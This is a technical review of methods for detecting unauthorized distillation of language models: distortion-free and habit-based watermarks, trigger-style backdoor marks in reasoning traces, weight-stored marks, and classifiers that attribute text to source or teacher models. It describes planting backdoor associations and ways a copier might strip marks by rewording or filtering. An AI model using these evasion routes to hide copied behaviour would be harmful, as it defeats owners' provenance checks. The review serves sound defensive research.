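*Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (Ma, Yeoh and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 88.8% for the same teacher without a watermark. The paper used a different set of GSM8K questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a $\lambda$ of 256 lowers the teacher's score by more than 35 points.

At the 40% settings, the teacher failed at simple arithmetic. One problem was to find the percentage of flowers in a garden that were not roses, given 25 roses among 100 flowers. The correct answer is 75%, but the teacher's output was 95% with the uniform boost and 28.63% with antidistillation fingerprinting.

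Xu and colleagues trained 100 marked students with each method, at the 67% and 66% settings. With closed access, unknown data and a Llama student, they detected 55% of the students marked by their method and 24% of those marked by the uniform boost, using a threshold that none of the 100 clean students crossed. With their method, an owner would give up around 20 points of accuracy and still miss almost half the students.

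No company would accept this for ordinary customers. Xu and colleagues suggest turning the mark on only when a stream of requests looks like an attempt to copy the model. The student might then train on a mixture of marked and unmarked replies. When they tested such mixtures at the 52% and 47% settings, both methods became weaker as the marked share fell. Xu and colleagues' method generally worked better until the share was so small that neither worked well.

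Their advantage was less consistent when the tester had the student's exact training text. Both methods then left much stronger traces, and on GSM8K with a Llama student they performed about equally. The choice of proxy also affected how useful the text was to the student. When the proxy and the student were the same model, training on marked replies barely reduced the student's accuracy, whereas the uniform boost reduced it more.

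### Keeping the watermark and improving the test

An owner who doesn't want to damage the teacher's answers can look for a better test. In *Watermark Basins*, Chang, Elsahar and colleagues (2026) trained students on text with ordinary distortion-free watermarks. They found that a watermark moves the student's weights in a direction specific to the key, in addition to the much larger movement from learning the task.

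Their test looks for this direction using only the student's replies:

1. The tester takes a small clean model, the *probe*, and calculates how its weights would have to change to make the student's replies more likely.
2. The tester repeats the calculation for text that the teacher wrote with the real key, and for text it wrote with many decoy keys.
3. The tester removes the 100 directions in which the text of clean models varies most, since these mainly reflect the task and the format.
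4. The tester ranks all the keys by how closely their remaining directions match the student's.

If $m$ of the $M$ decoys match at least as well as the real key, the p-value is $(m+1)/(M+1)$. Reaching 0.001 therefore takes at least 999 decoys, and the teacher has to generate text under every one of them.

Chang and colleagues tested 1,200 student models that had 135 million to 8.2 billion parameters and were trained on mathematical reasoning. They set the false alarm rate to 0.1%.

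| Watermark window | Students detected, new test | Students detected, counting favoured tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 79% | 29% |
| 3 tokens | 45% | 1.3% |

These rates are not directly comparable with Xu and colleagues' 55%, because the models, watermarks and thresholds differ. But they suggest that a better test can help an owner at least as much as a more learnable mark, without making the teacher's answers worse. The new test still worked after the student was compressed or trained with reinforcement learning, but further training on clean text could weaken it.

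### A conversational habit as the mark

*Asking Back* (Yang, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2026) uses a conversational habit as the mark instead of token statistics. The owner adds a hidden instruction to the teacher's prompt so that the teacher's replies contain the habit.

In the strongest of the three versions tested, the teacher ends every reply with a question about what the user intends to do with the answer. In the second, it does this for about 20% of prompts. In the third, about 20% of replies include advice instead, with wording such as "In practice, this works best when". When asked what 3 + 3 is, one student answered 6 and added, "What will you be using this calculation for in your project?"

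The teacher was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. The students were Gemma, OLMo and Qwen models with about 1 billion parameters each, which had not been trained as assistants. Each student trained once on about 3,000 replies, using low-rank adapters. Yang and colleagues trained 63 students, one for each combination of three model families, seven versions of the data and three random seeds. They asked each student 561 new questions without the hidden instruction, and another language model judged whether the replies showed the habit. The table gives the share of replies that showed it, averaged over the seeds.

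| Mark in the training text | Teacher | Gemma | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question in every reply | 90.9% | 80.9% | 73.6% | 41.1% |
| Question in about 20% | 17.9% | 15.5% | 32.0% | 16.0% |
| No mark, judged for questions | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Advice in about 20% | 17.1% | 11.7% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| No mark, judged for advice | 1.2% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.8% |

All three families learned all three marks. The judge's verdicts agreed well with three people's on a sample of 200 replies. Agreement would be weaker for advice at its natural frequency, so the figures for advice are less certain.

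The second row fits the cross-entropy argument. The teacher produced its question on a fixed set of prompts, but nothing in a prompt showed whether it belonged to the set. A student could therefore do no better than produce the question at the teacher's overall rate. Gemma and Qwen came close to that rate, while OLMo produced the question at nearly twice the teacher's rate with all three seeds. Yang and colleagues suggest that the small model may have concentrated its learning too heavily on the question, but they haven't tested this.

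A habit is much easier to detect than a bias toward certain tokens. If the question used as a mark appears in 16% of a student's replies, a sample of 50 replies will contain it about eight times, compared with about once for an unmarked Qwen student. Anyone can run this test through an ordinary chat window.

Proving where the habit came from is harder. As with a natural fingerprint, nobody knows how often it appears by chance, and other companies may also train their chatbots to ask follow-up questions. Yang and colleagues chose students without assistant training to avoid this confusion. Their unmarked students learned from the same teacher's plain replies, so the low rates in the table don't show how often an unrelated commercial chatbot would ask such a question. The experiment is good evidence that students inherit the habit, but an owner would need more evidence to accuse a particular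 developer.

The evidence on paraphrasing is also limited. Yang and colleagues used a program called DIPPER to reword the users' prompts, then had the teacher answer them again. The teacher asked its question in 60.4% of these replies, down from 90.9%. Students trained on them asked it in 47.9% of their own replies for Gemma, 54.9% for OLMo and 17.7% for Qwen. When only 20% of the training replies contained the question, the students' rates fell to between 2.2% and 8.6%. After correcting for the teacher's own loss, Yang and colleagues report that students retained between 21% and 112% of the mark. Without the correction, the range is 14% to 75%.

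A developer trying to remove the mark would reword the teacher's replies, not the prompts, and Yang and colleagues did not test that. They expect a simple filter could delete a question at the end of every reply, but the advice should be harder to remove because it is part of the answer.

Users didn't seem to mind the marks. Twenty lab members and invited participants each had five conversations with the teacher and rated them from 1 to 5. The average rating for each marked version was within 0.2 points of the unmarked one. The study was small, and its formal test could only rule out differences of a full point, so it could have missed mild annoyance.

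### Rewritten reasoning and marked neurons

Ma and colleagues put their mark in the teacher's reasoning texts. A second language model rewrites 10% of them to include a secret association of the form "trigger = target", while keeping the answer correct. The mark is a kind of backdoor, and the tester checks for it by giving the student the trigger.

With a 7-billion-parameter teacher and the GSM8K problems, five queries detected the mark in 100% of trials on Llama-3.1-8B, 98% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 55% on Llama-3.2-3B. With twenty queries, detection on Llama-3.2-3B rose to 99%. False alarms on students without the mark occurred in at most 2% of trials. However, the trials varied the prompts, which gives weaker evidence about false alarms than testing many separately trained students would. The teacher's accuracy rose from 88.8% to 91.0% because the rewriting model corrected some of the teacher's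 mistakes.

The mark remained detectable after Ma and colleagues reworded the teacher's text. It also remained detectable after they deleted the three tokens on either side of every equals sign, which badly hurt the student's mathematics. They assumed that the developer doesn't know the secret association. But a developer who noticed the same odd equation in unrelated problems could delete the marked examples, as with any backdoor.

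The forum post *How To Catch a Distilled Model* proposes storing the mark in the teacher's weights. The owner picks neurons that are active in 1% to 50% of contexts and assigns each one a keyed pattern over 256 tokens. The owner then fine-tunes the teacher to make some of these tokens slightly more likely and others less likely whenever that neuron is active. To test a student, the owner compares the student's token probabilities in contexts where the neurons are active and inactive, then checks whether the real key fits better than 1,000 random ones.

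This is the least tested of the proposals. The post reports results for only one pair of related models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The mark passed the test when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities. When the student trained only on text, the p-value was 0.012, or 0.035 after subtracting the unmarked teacher's own tendencies. Neither value met the threshold the post had set.

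## Classifiers that tell which model wrote a text

A natural fingerprint has no key, so a tester can't calculate in advance where it should appear. Testers usually look for one by training a classifier on text from several models, then measuring how often it correctly identifies the source of text outside its training set.

All the models have to answer the same prompts. Otherwise the classifier might only learn that one model was answering questions about cooking and another about law. If the classifier beats chance on the held-out answers, the models' output distributions differ, and that difference is their natural fingerprint. *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models* (2025) similarly treats each model as a probability distribution over token sequences, and attribution as a statistical test on samples from that distribution.

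### What the accuracy shows

With two models, accuracy has an exact meaning. Let $P(x)$ and $Q(x)$ be the probabilities that each model produces the text $x$, and suppose each model wrote half of the test texts. The best possible classifier always names the model that is more likely to have written the text. Its accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_x \max\big(P(x),Q(x)\big) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4}\sum_x \big|P(x)-Q(x)\big|$$

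because the larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the distance between them. No real classifier can do better, so its accuracy sets a minimum on how much the models differ. An accuracy of 60%, for example, means that there is some set of texts that one model writes at least 20 percentage points more often than the other.

A classifier can tell two models apart by combining many word choices, even if each one is only weak evidence. Suppose one model chooses "large" over "big" 60% of the time and another does so 50% of the time. From a single choice, the best classifier is right 55% of the time. With 100 independent choices, counting them gives an accuracy of about 84%, and with 400, about 98%.

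Failing to beat chance is much weaker evidence about whether the models differ. They may have the same output distribution, but the classifier may also be too simple, or the prompts may not bring out the difference. Suzuki and colleagues tried to tell apart six 7-billion-parameter base models, for which random guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. A classifier that only counted tokens reached 49.2%, while a neural network reached 85.0% on the same texts.

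A classifier can also fail when the models' weights are known to differ. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) trained low-rank adapters for Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics problems, then increased the adapters' strength in steps. The adapted model became easier to distinguish from the original as the strength increased, but accuracy in telling models at adjacent steps apart mostly stayed close to chance.

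If a classifier can tell two models' texts apart, that doesn't prove their weights differ. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the hardware and software running a model leave small but detectable numerical traces in its text. In principle, a classifier could therefore distinguish two copies of the same model running on different machines.

### From word counts to neural networks

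The early methods came from research on human authorship. McGovern and colleagues treated each language model as an author with its own style. They counted short sequences of words, characters and parts of speech, and gave the counts to a classifier made of decision trees.

On one collection of texts, the classifier's F1 scores were 0.88 for people, 0.94 for ChatGPT and 0.92 for Claude. An F1 score, which is at most 1, combines the share of a source's texts that the classifier identifies with the share of its attributions to that source that are correct. In the simpler task of separating human from machine text, the method worked about as well on new subjects as on those in its training data, but it missed many more texts from a model absent from that data. Most of the texts had 300 to 500 words, and the collections did not include GPT-4.

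In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced the hand-picked features with a neural network. They collected 11,000 texts from each model, trained the classifier on 10,000 of them and tested it on the other 1,000. The classifier was a fine-tuned LLM2vec, a language model adapted to turn a text into a list of numbers. It read the first 512 tokens of each text.

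| Group | Models | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat models | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 | 97.1% | 20% |
| Instruct models | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B v0.3 | 96.3% | 25% |
| Base models | The same four before they learned to follow instructions | 87.3% | 25% |
| One family | Qwen2.5 instruct models with 7, 14, 32 and 72 billion parameters | 59.8% | 25% |

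These models date from 2024, and newer ones have since replaced them, but the result is very unlikely to be due to chance. With 5,000 test texts, the accuracy of random guessing on the chat models would typically differ from 20% by only about half a percentage point.

The classifiers also worked on new kinds of prompts. When Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on the instruct models' answers to one set of prompts and tested it on the models' answers to another, accuracy was between 88.3% and 99.1%.

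Models in the same family were harder to tell apart. The classifier distinguished the Qwen models with 14 and 32 billion parameters with 63.1% accuracy, and those with 14 and 72 billion with 85.5%. But it distinguished the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5 7B with 96.8% accuracy, so training a model to follow instructions changes its output a great deal, at least in that case. The lower accuracy for base models in the table isn't a fair measure of this change, because the base models were continuing web pages while the instruct models were answering users.

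Sampling settings had little effect on the text that the classifier could detect. Sun and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B generate text with four common sampling methods, and the classifier's accuracy at telling two methods apart ranged from 50.0% to 59.6%, where chance is 50%. When they varied only the temperature, using five values between 0 and 1, accuracy was 37.9%. This is nearly double the 20% expected by chance, though they describe it as only marginally better. Temperature therefore leaves a trace, but one far too weak to explain how well the classifier separated the five chat models.

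### Where the classifier finds the signal

To locate the fingerprint, Sun and colleagues removed different kinds of information from the texts and trained a new classifier on each version. Results for the instruct models were close to those for the chat models.

| Version of the text | What the classifier can still use | Chat models | Base models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Everything | 97.1% | 87.3% |
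| No punctuation, formatting or other special characters | Words in their original order | 95.1% | 75.4% |
| Same, with words shuffled | Which words appear, and how often | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Same, with letters shuffled | Which letters appear, and how often | 39.1% | 38.9% |
| Formatting only, with "xxx" in place of the text | Headings, lists, bold, italics and code blocks | 73.1% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrased | Content and much of the structure | 91.4% | 71.7% |
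| Translated into Chinese | Content and much of the structure, but few English words | 91.8% | 74.0% |
| Summarised in one paragraph | The main points | 58.1% | 44.7% |

Shuffling the words destroys grammar and the order of ideas, but the classifier still identified the chat models 88.9% of the time. A much simpler classifier that used only the frequencies of single words and word pairs reached 85.5%. Claude used common words such as "the" and "of" less often than the other chat models. ChatGPT favoured "certainly", "such as" and "overall", while Claude favoured "according to" and "based on".

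Letters carry much less information. Letter frequencies are similar across the models, so the accuracy of 39.1% may partly come from the length of the texts, which shuffling doesn't change.

Formatting was a strong clue to which chat model wrote a text, since many of Claude's replies had no bold text or headings and the other models used them more. It was a poor clue for the base models, which mostly wrote plain text.

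A classifier can identify most replies from vocabulary alone and many of the same replies from formatting alone, so these accuracies can't be added up. If vocabulary or formatting is removed, the classifier can still use the other, so a small drop in accuracy doesn't show that the removed information was unimportant.

### How much of the signal is meaning

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to paraphrase, translate and summarise the replies. Classification accuracy stayed above 90% for paraphrases and translations of the chat models' replies, so they concluded that a reply's meaning reveals its source more than its exact word choice does.

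The experiment doesn't establish this, because a paraphrase keeps more than meaning. In one example, ChatGPT answers a question about loneliness with eleven numbered points, each starting with a bold phrase. The paraphrase keeps the eleven points, their order and the bold phrases, and ends with the same reminder that everyone experiences loneliness differently. It also keeps some wording, such as "phone calls, video chats". Claude's original answer had seven numbered headings with short bullet points underneath and no bold phrases. A classifier could easily separate the two by layout.

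Each retrained classifier could learn whatever clues the rewriting left behind. Its accuracy therefore shows that enough information survived to identify the source model, but not that the original classifier relied on that information. A detector that has not been retrained can do much worse on rewritten text. When McGovern and colleagues tested their detector of machine text on passages reworded by the paraphrasing program DIPPER, its F1 score fell from 0.99 to 0.76.

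The summaries are better evidence that content matters, because they turn every reply into one paragraph. Accuracy on them is 58.1%, nearly three times the chance rate. But a summary can preserve the order and emphasis of the original points.

Modarres and colleagues came closer to separating these influences by fully paraphrasing each reply and also removing its surface features. They cropped its beginning and end, removed the formatting and punctuation, and made everything lowercase. The table gives accuracies for eight models, where chance is 12.5%. An *embedding* is a list of numbers meant to represent a text's meaning.

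| Version of the text | All features | Embedding only |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81.4% | 66.0% |
| Surface features removed | 67.0% | 50.9% |
| Fully paraphrased | 71.9% | 57.8% |
| Fully paraphrased, then surface features removed | 55.9% | 41.9% |

An accuracy of 55.9% means a considerable part of the fingerprint is outside the formatting and exact wording. It could be in which points a model raises, how it orders them, or how much it writes about each. The paraphrasing program may also have kept some of the original words.

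Cropping alone reduced the embedding's accuracy to 60.8%. Removing formatting, capitals and punctuation reduced it further to 50.9%, although these changes hardly affect what a reply means. The embedding must therefore contain information about style as well as meaning.

Some of the fingerprint is probably in the meaning of the text, but neither experiment measures how much. A developer who collects a teacher's replies and rewords them may not remove everything that identifies the teacher.

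### Newer models and more restricted tasks

Several of the eight models that Modarres and colleagues compared are newer than Sun and colleagues' models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemma 4 and a version of DeepSeek-V4 Flash. Their classifier was 81.4% accurate, compared with 97.1% for Sun and colleagues' classifier. This doesn't mean that models have become more alike, because the newer classifier was much simpler, had to choose among eight models instead of five, and learned from about 640 replies per model instead of 10,000.

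The task made a large difference. Modarres and colleagues trained a classifier on three sets of prompts and tested it on a fourth, with 40 prompts for each of five tasks.

| Task | Accuracy, with chance at 12.5% |
|---|---|
| Arguments and advice | 95.3% |
| Creative writing | 87.8% |
| Explanation | 84.7% |
| Combining information from given sources | 39.4% |
| Rewriting a given text | 35.9% |

When the prompt supplies most of the content, a model has fewer choices in what it writes. Watermarks are weak in predictable text for much the same reason. A student model might therefore learn less about its teacher's habits from a data set of rewriting tasks than from one of open questions.

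In *I Know Which LLM Wrote Your Code Last Summer*, Bisztray, Gruschka and colleagues (2025) found strong fingerprints in code, even though code would seem to leave less freedom than prose. They had eight models write 4,000 C programs each. Among five of the models, a neural classifier identified the source 95.4% of the time, and it distinguished GPT-4.1 from GPT-4o with 97.6% accuracy.

Programs that do the same job can differ in variable names, comments, indentation and structure. However, the 4,000 tasks were variations on 300 templates. If variations on the same template appeared in both the training and test sets, accuracy could be lower on programming tasks not based on those templates.

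These experiments used finished answers and programs. A classifier that works on answers wouldn't necessarily work on the reasoning that a model writes before its answer, which is a different kind of text. This matters for student models trained on reasoning from models such as DeepSeek-R1.

### Short texts, requested styles and other languages

A chat model that often opens its replies the same way can be identified from a few words. Sun and colleagues' classifiers identified the correct model about half the time from only the first token of each reply, for both the chat and the instruct models. Accuracy rose with the length of the text and levelled off beyond about 256 tokens.

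Editing makes it much harder to tell which model wrote a short passage. After paraphrasing replies and removing their surface features, Modarres and colleagues identified the model about 22% of the time from the first 50 words and 27% from the last 50, with chance at 12.5%. The ending was the most informative part at every length they tried, so the fingerprint isn't confined to stock openings.

Asking a model to change its style had little effect on the classifier's accuracy. When Sun and colleagues told the instruct models to answer in one paragraph of at most 100 words, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 93.0%. Asking for plain text without lists or bold type reduced it to 91.4%. Asking a model to imitate a particular writer could reduce accuracy more than these changes to length and layout.

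Modarres and colleagues also tested English, Persian and Mandarin Chinese. Their classifiers worked when trained and tested in the same language but did poorly when tested in a different one, with accuracy of 20% to 39% using all the features that could be used across languages. Most of what the classifiers learned was evidently specific to the language, as expected given the importance of word choice.

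Identifying the model is difficult partly because the subject of a prompt affects the text much more than the model's habits do. Modarres and colleagues corrected for this by averaging the embeddings of all eight models' replies to a prompt, then subtracting the average from each. This raised the embedding's accuracy from 66.0% to 83.8% on the original English replies and improved transfer between languages in every case. The correction requires a reply from every candidate model to the same prompt, so it is more useful for examining a model that the tester can query than for tracing a text found online.

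### How little has to differ in training

Training data appears to be the largest source of natural fingerprints. In the experiment with six base models, the most useful tokens for Suzuki and colleagues' simple classifier included formatting marks, web-page labels such as "Category", and strings such as "XXXX", which often replaced personal information. These tokens probably reflect how each developer collected and cleaned its web pages.

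To see what else matters, Suzuki and colleagues trained their own models on identical data and changed one setting at a time. The table shows how accurately a neural classifier could tell apart the three models in each group. Guessing at random would be right 33.3% of the time.

| What differed between the three models | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Size (0.5, 1 or 3 billion parameters) | 55.6% |
| Learning rate | 49.4% |
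| Random seed | 46.1% |
| Weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small | 43.0% |
| Initial weights only | 39.9% |

The accuracies are much lower than for models trained on different data, but they all exceed chance. A tester therefore can't assume that two models write alike just because they were trained on the same text.

The effect of the seed may be weaker in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the token probabilities of models trained with different seeds. After diverging early in training, larger models became more alike again, while smaller ones never did. The probabilities also converged more reliably for common words and grammatical words than for rarer ones. Suzuki and colleagues' seed experiment used models with 1 billion parameters, so its accuracy may not apply to today's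 large chat models.

Classifiers can distinguish a student model's text from its teacher's. Modarres and colleagues compared three distilled models with their teachers and got accuracies of 74.6%, 77.9% and 99.6%, where guessing would give 50%. A student can inherit many of its teacher's habits and still be easy to tell apart because it differs in others.

### When the source isn't on the list

All these classifiers choose from a fixed list of models, so if the real source isn't on the list, they pick a wrong one. Researchers can add new models, but only once they know about them and have collected some of their text.

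In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave a single text to each of five recent language models and asked which model had written it. The five models had no list to choose from, no examples and no web access. The texts were stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models from 11 companies.

| Model asked to name the source | Right company, texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google | Right company, texts from eight others | Right model, all texts |
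|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The best results show that the largest companies' models still have recognisable styles in 2026, but the exact version is much harder to name. Opus 5.5 named the right version about half the time for the three oldest models, released before mid-2025, and never for the 24 released in 2026. It usually named an older model from the same company, perhaps because its training data contained little text from the newer ones.

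The 97.8% in the table is the share of the three companies' texts that Opus 5.5 recognised, not the probability that an answer naming one of them is right. The overall accuracies imply that these companies made 13 of the 34 models. If Opus 5.5 attributed nearly all the texts it got wrong to these companies, an answer naming one of them would be right only about 43% of the time. Anyone using such an answer to accuse a developer would need to know how Opus 5.5 labels texts from unfamiliar sources.

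Desai and colleagues also asked the detecting models to explain their answers. The models associated GPT with hedged claims, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. These descriptions differ from the word habits that Sun and colleagues found in 2024, although the two experiments used different kinds of writing. The explanations also may not reflect what determined the answers.

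The traits that detecting models cite can help explain their mistakes. When the detecting models attributed a text from an open-weight model to Claude, they usually cited few of the traits that distinguish Claude's writing. In most of these cases, they had probably guessed a familiar name. A wrong attribution is therefore only weak evidence that one model writes like another, unless the text also shows the other model's distinctive habits.

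## Teacher traits found in students without any watermark

Researchers can use classifiers like these to study what a student picks up from its teacher when nobody has watermarked the text. There are three different claims to test:

- Students trained on the same teacher's text become more alike.
- Students trained on different teachers' text can be told apart.
- A tester can work out which teacher a student had.

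Only the last would help a company that suspects a rival of copying its model. Two students could differ clearly from each other even if neither resembled its own teacher more than it resembled other models.

### Students of the same teacher and of different teachers

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned the base models Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B on UltraChat, a collection of dialogues generated by ChatGPT. This reduced a classifier's accuracy at telling the two models apart from 96.5% to 59.8% (guessing would give 50%). By the earlier formula, the minimum difference between the models fell from 93 percentage points to about 20.

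The two students clearly became more alike, but this doesn't show that they became more like ChatGPT. Dialogues written by people would also have taught both models to answer questions in a similar format. Sun and colleagues did not report a comparison with such dialogues, so some of the similarity may come from training on the same data rather than from picking up ChatGPT's traits.

They then varied the teacher while keeping the student the same. They had the instruct versions of Llama and Gemma answer the same UltraChat prompts and fine-tuned one copy of the Qwen2.5 7B base model on each set of answers. A classifier distinguished the two students with 98.9% accuracy, compared with 99.9% for the two teachers.

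This is strong evidence that students inherit natural fingerprints, because the researchers deliberately varied only the answers. A different random seed can also make two models distinguishable, but the effect Suzuki and colleagues measured was far too weak to explain 98.9%. However, the classifier learned from the students' own text, so the experiment doesn't show whether a tester could match each student to its teacher.

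### Why simple similarity fails

In *Who Taught You That?*, Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues (2025) tried to identify which teacher model a student had learned from. Their students were copies of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. The five possible teachers were Llama 3 8B and 70B, Mistral 7B, Mixtral and Gemma 2 9B. The students learned to summarise texts, answer questions with reasoning, or follow general instructions.

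Giving the student and all the candidate teachers the same prompts and picking the teacher with the most similar answers didn't work. For students of Llama 3 8B, the right teacher scored highest on a measure of shared words for news summaries, but other models scored higher for science questions and general instructions. Used alone, similarity scores gave an average AUC of about 0.52. The AUC is the probability that a test ranks a randomly chosen true match above a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance.

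Another method uses *perplexity*, which is high when a model gives a text low probability. Gemma gave high perplexities to summaries written by its own student, although a teacher might be expected to give its student's text the lowest perplexity of all the candidate teachers.

I suspect both methods fail for similar reasons. Answers to the same question share many words whoever writes them. Candidates also have different baselines. One model may write in a generic style close to other models', and another may give high perplexities to almost any text. These differences can easily hide the smaller effect of training.

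Wadhwa and colleagues did better by looking at grammar instead of words. They replaced each word with its part of speech, so that "let me check the answer" becomes verb, pronoun, verb, article, noun. They found the 50 most common patterns of four parts of speech in the teachers' text, trained a simple classifier to recognise each teacher by its patterns, and applied the classifier to the students' text. The table gives its accuracy and that of two classifiers that used the words themselves. Guessing would give 0.20.

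| Training task | Part-of-speech patterns | Sequences of 1 to 4 words | BERT, a neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of medical papers | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Common-sense questions | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.44 |
| News summaries | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Questions about physical relationships | 0.59 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| General instructions | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Summaries of film reviews | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
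| Science questions | 0.51 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Part-of-speech patterns worked best on six of the seven tasks, though often by a small margin. Even the word classifiers beat chance on every task, so the students' vocabulary contained information about the teacher that raw similarity didn't extract well.

Since every student started as GPT-2, differences between base models can't explain the results. But the classifier had to choose one of the five teachers, and the real teacher was always among them. It also classified the students immediately after they learned from the teacher, whereas a company usually trains a model further before releasing it.

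### Comparing a student with a pool of candidates

Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Retrospective Distillation Attribution via Normalized Response Similarity*, designed a test called SCOUT for released models. It needs only text from the student and the candidate teachers, and it can decline to name anyone. It works as follows:

1. The tester gives the student and every candidate the same prompts, usually 200, and keeps the first 2,000 characters of each reply.
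2. A program replaces the words with their parts of speech and counts every sequence of three, four or five tags. Formatting marks stay in. The average counts for a candidate are its *profile*.
3. The program discards the 15% of patterns whose frequency varies least between candidates, relative to their average frequency. A pattern that all the candidates use equally often can't help to tell them apart.
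4. The program measures the distance between each of the student's replies and each candidate's profile. The distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists of counts, so it is 0 if they have the same proportions.
5. The program adjusts each distance for how close the other candidates are to that profile.

The adjustment is the main improvement. If $\delta_i(S,T)$ is the distance between student $S$'s reply to prompt $i$ and the profile of candidate $T$, the score is

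$$Z(S,T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\delta_i(S,T)-\mu_i(T)}{\sigma(T)}$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts, $\mu_i(T)$ is the average distance from the other candidates' replies to $T$'s profile on the same prompt, and $\sigma(T)$ is the standard deviation of those distances over all prompts. The candidate with the lowest $Z$ is the best match.

Suppose a student's average distance is 0.30 from candidate A and 0.34 from candidate B. The other candidates average 0.32 from A, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 0.44 from B, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The student's score is therefore −0.5 for A and −2.0 for B. B is the better match by this score because the student is unusually close to it, whereas almost every model is close to A.

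SCOUT abstains from naming a teacher if the gap between the two lowest scores (1.5 here) is below a threshold. The tester sets this threshold using other students whose teachers are known.

### Identifying DeepSeek-R1 in later models

DeepSeek's small Qwen models, trained on text from R1, are a useful test because other groups have trained them further and published the results. Jang and colleagues tested twelve descendants of two of these distilled models, which have 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. Ten had gone through reinforcement learning or similar training without any more text from R1, while the other two had been trained on R1's text again.

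The tester had to choose from ten candidates, including R1, OpenAI's o1 and o3, and several Claude models. The table shows how many of the twelve descendants each method attributed to R1 on two sets of mathematics prompts and two of conversation prompts.

| Method | Mathematics | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 12, 12 | 12, 12 |
| DistillDetect, with the model from before distillation | 12, 12 | 0, 4 |
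| DistillDetect, with the already distilled model | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 9, 9 | 1, 1 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 as judge | 12, 11 | 0, 1 |
| Solar Pro 4 as judge | 12, 12 | 1, 1 |

*Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (Rawat, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces DistillDetect, which compares the student with an earlier version of itself to find which candidate teacher's text has become more likely. The earlier version must predate distillation, because otherwise the comparison mostly shows the effect of later training. Outside testers often can't get such a version.

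With only five prompts, SCOUT correctly attributed an average of 10.7 of the twelve descendants on one mathematics set and 11.7 on one conversation set. A watermark test on a student's replies can take hundreds of thousands of tokens. But the watermark test provides a p-value that follows from the key, while SCOUT only shows which of the chosen candidates fits best.

The twelve-out-of-twelve result is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the descendants come from two parents and one teacher. A method that always answered "R1" would have got the same score on them. R1 was the wrong answer for only two models in this test, the Qwen base models from before distillation, and SCOUT correctly did not attribute either of them to R1.

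SCOUT also tended to identify or miss the descendants together. On one conversation set, it identified all twelve when Jang and colleagues discarded 15% of the patterns, but only one when they discarded 25% or none. The twelve models evidently share whatever the test detects, so identifying all twelve is closer to two successes than to twelve independent ones. On the mathematics prompts, SCOUT identified all twelve at every filter setting the researchers tried.

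### Tests with different teachers and a missing teacher

To test SCOUT with several teachers, Jang and colleagues trained their own students, which had 1.5 to 4 billion parameters. The teachers were GPT-OSS-120B, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen-3-8B. Each student learned from about 1,000 replies, on either mathematics or conversation. The researchers kept only the students that improved on a standard test, 19 in each group.

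The students had picked up recognisable habits:

| Teacher | Examples from its students' replies |
|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | "Compute product", "Thus upper" |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | "## Step 2", "Step 3: Apply" |
| Qwen-3-8B | "Let me recall", "Okay, let me" |

GPT-OSS-120B often leaves out subjects and articles in its reasoning, and so did its students. These habits remained after the researchers removed the special labels that some teachers put around their reasoning, so the students hadn't just copied the labels.

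The researchers ran each test with the true teacher in the pool of candidates, then again without it, when the only right response was to abstain. A fourth model, Gemma-3-27B-it, was always in the pool, although no student had trained on its text. Numbers in the table are students out of 19. Where two numbers appear, the result depended on which other students the researchers used to set the threshold.

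| Method | Mathematics, teacher named | Mathematics, false accusations | Conversation, teacher named | Conversation, false accusations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCOUT | 18 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| DistillDetect | 11 | 3 or 10 | 13 | 5 or 12 |
| Part-of-speech classifier | 14 | 11 | 11 | 0 |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 15 | 6 | 12 | 3 |
| Solar Pro 4 | 15 | 4 | 15 | 5 |

This is better evidence than the R1 descendants provide, because the right answer varied and SCOUT could have identified the wrong model. But the trials are small, and even if the 19 students were independent, zero misidentifications among them would be compatible with a true misidentification rate of almost 15%.

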